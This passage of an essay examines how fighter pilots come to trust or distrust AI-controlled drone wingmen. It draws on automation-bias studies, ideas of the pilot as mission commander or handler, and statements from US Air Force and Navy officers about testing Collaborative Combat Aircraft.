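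A more likely example of disuse came from flights that measured how the aircraft responded to rapid, repeated movements of the controls. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they made them themselves than when the system did, even though they knew that the system could control the aircraft more finely. Wang and colleagues point to the sense of control and the physical stress of the motion. Pride seems an unlikely reason, since pilots don't win admiration for making these movements. Violent motion is easier to bear when one is causing it, and this may matter more in a fighter, which manoeuvres far more violently than a light aircraft.

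### A little experience of AI

Pilots will come to these systems with varying experience of AI in general. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested how such experience affects reliance, in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, who had no special knowledge of air combat. Participants identified aircraft, and many received advice and could then change their answers.

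People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

If pilots follow the same curve, disuse should be most common at the very beginning, and the risk of misuse should grow after the first few successful flights. A squadron that measured trust only when it introduced its drones might still be correcting for disuse when misuse had become the greater problem. But most of Horowitz and Kahn's participants had no expertise in identifying aircraft, whereas a veteran fighter pilot may know little about AI and a great deal about the decision it is advising on. The national security professionals discounted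 an algorithm's advice, which suggests that expertise could keep such a pilot sceptical for longer. Teaching may help, since the West Point cadets, who had some training with AI, judged its advice better than the public did. Neither group consisted of experienced fighter pilots.

### The pilot as mission commander

Advocates of uncrewed wingmen often say that the pilot's job will grow. The Air Force described the F-22 pilot in the October test as an airborne "quarterback", the player who directs an American football team's attack. Panelists in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* used the same word for aviators, while other advocates speak of a "mission commander". The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots* (2025) also predicts that drones will work with pilots, though it lists human trust as an obstacle, along with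 delays and false outputs from AI systems.

Calling these pilots mission commanders could be more than flattery, because American squadrons already use the title. A new fighter pilot starts as a wingman, may qualify to lead a formation, and can eventually qualify to command a mission involving many aircraft. The title has prestige because pilots earn it from other pilots. A drone that makes every pilot a leader offers something the profession already values, much as the F-15 offered wingmen their own chance to shoot. The F-22 pilot also keeps flying the F-22, because the uncrewed wingman takes over the work of another aircraft.

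Leung and colleagues' cooking experiment gives some support to this way of presenting the machine. Telling pilots "You command the drones" gives them the credit, as the more successful advertisement did for keen cooks. The message may work as long as it is true. If the software picks the targets and proposes the attack, and pilots only have to consent, they will notice that they are approving more than commanding. The medical students and doctors who had to sign off an AI's decisions were in roughly that position, and they felt more threatened.

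The idea is also older than its advocates sometimes suggest. It resembles the role of systems manager that designers proposed for pilots in the 1980s. By McDaniel's account, pilots rejected that role because machines could not yet fly well enough. If they accept it now that software can fly a fighter through close combat, reliability was probably the main obstacle. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a pilot who commands a separate drone gives up less than one who hands over the controls of their own aircraft. The X-62A and Centaur are closer to what the 1980s designers proposed.

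Making every pilot a commander poses a practical problem, because pilots learn to lead by flying as wingmen for people who lead well. If drones fill many of the wingmen's places, young pilots will get less of that practice, or will get it by directing software that doesn't challenge them in the debrief. Someone who raises this objection may be nostalgic for their own training, but an air force could test it by measuring how well the new pilots perform.

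Wood proposes another role, the handler. He compares autonomous systems with working dogs, whose handlers know their animals' habits, train with them for a long time and remain responsible for what they do. This is an attractive description of calibrated trust, because a good handler knows what the dog can't do. Fighter pilots would probably be less willing to accept this role than that of quarterback, the star of the team, because most people remember the dog rather than its handler.

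### What pilots working with drones say

The Air Force has assigned its Experimental Operations Unit to work out how to use the drones. In April 2026 the unit flew the YFQ-44A in an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, emphasised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* that a "warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" had controlled the aircraft on every sortie. In July the unit took drones to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to practise agile combat employment (U.S. Air Force, 2026), in which aircraft operate from scattered bases.

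Jensen describes a keen but conditional attitude. In *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his unit treats the software "much like we would a student pilot". The software first has to show that it can fly, stay in its allotted airspace and avoid other aircraft. The unit adds harder tasks as its confidence grows, and hopes the software will eventually be as good as a highly proficient fighter pilot.

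This approach should come close to producing calibrated trust, because pilots base their confidence in the machine on what it has shown it can do, one task at a time. It also lets them act as instructors and judge the machine by a standard they respect. But comparing it to a student could mislead them. An instructor who has seen a student fly a difficult approach can reasonably assume that the student could manage an easy one. Software may do well at the hard task and fail at an easier one that its training didn't cover, so the unit would need to test simple tasks that no one would bother to test in a person.

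Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, who teaches strike fighter tactics in the US Navy, says that naval aviators must be able to trust drones as much as they trust human wingmen, according to TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*. TWZ notes that members of the Air Force and the Marine Corps have said similar things. Jbeily treats trust as something drones have to earn by flying with pilots, and he does not suggest that a drone is an insult to the profession.

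But the standard may be higher than it needs to be. A drone that is somewhat less dependable than a good human wingman can still be worth having if the alternative is no wingman, or if it takes a risk that a person would otherwise take. A pilot who left such a drone at home because it wasn't as good as a human wingman would be under-using it. Pilots trust human wingmen partly because those wingmen share the danger and have a conscience. This is part of what Wood calls moral trust, which a drone can't earn by flying more accurately.

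Public statements from serving pilots are mostly favourable, and it is hard to find one who openly objects to becoming a mission commander. This is poor evidence that pilots have no objections, because the officers who speak at conferences and in press releases are often those whose job is to make the programme succeed. General Ken Wilsbach, who praised the F-22 test, runs the service that is buying the drones. Scielzo and Lin's participants had less at stake. When asked to list the best and worst features of the experiment, the pilots had more good things to say about the drones than the novices did, while complaints about trust were spread similarly between the two groups. Those pilots averaged 50 years of age and about 1,600 flight hours, so they were not young enthusiasts. However, they were commenting on a two-hour simulator session, and none of them faced being replaced by a drone in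 their squadron.

If pilots resist working with drones, their flying may show it more clearly than what they say. Scielzo and Lin warn that pilots who lose trust in a drone may start to micromanage it, giving step-by-step orders for work it could do alone. Records of drone use would show such a pilot as a frequent user. The Emerald Flag exercise could provide better evidence. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes it as a completely new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. Observers could count how often pilots take back a task they have given to a drone, and note whether the drone was doing it badly at the time.

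The Air Force has also decided to give pilots the drones before they are finished. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) that an "85% solution" in a warfighter's hands today is infinitely better than a perfect one that never arrives. Early access gives pilots a say in the design and lets them learn the drones' weaknesses for themselves, but many will form their first opinions from unfinished aircraft. Some of the tasks they refuse to hand over will be ones the drones can't yet do. The Air Force will have to track those tasks so that it can tell pilots when the drones become able to do them.
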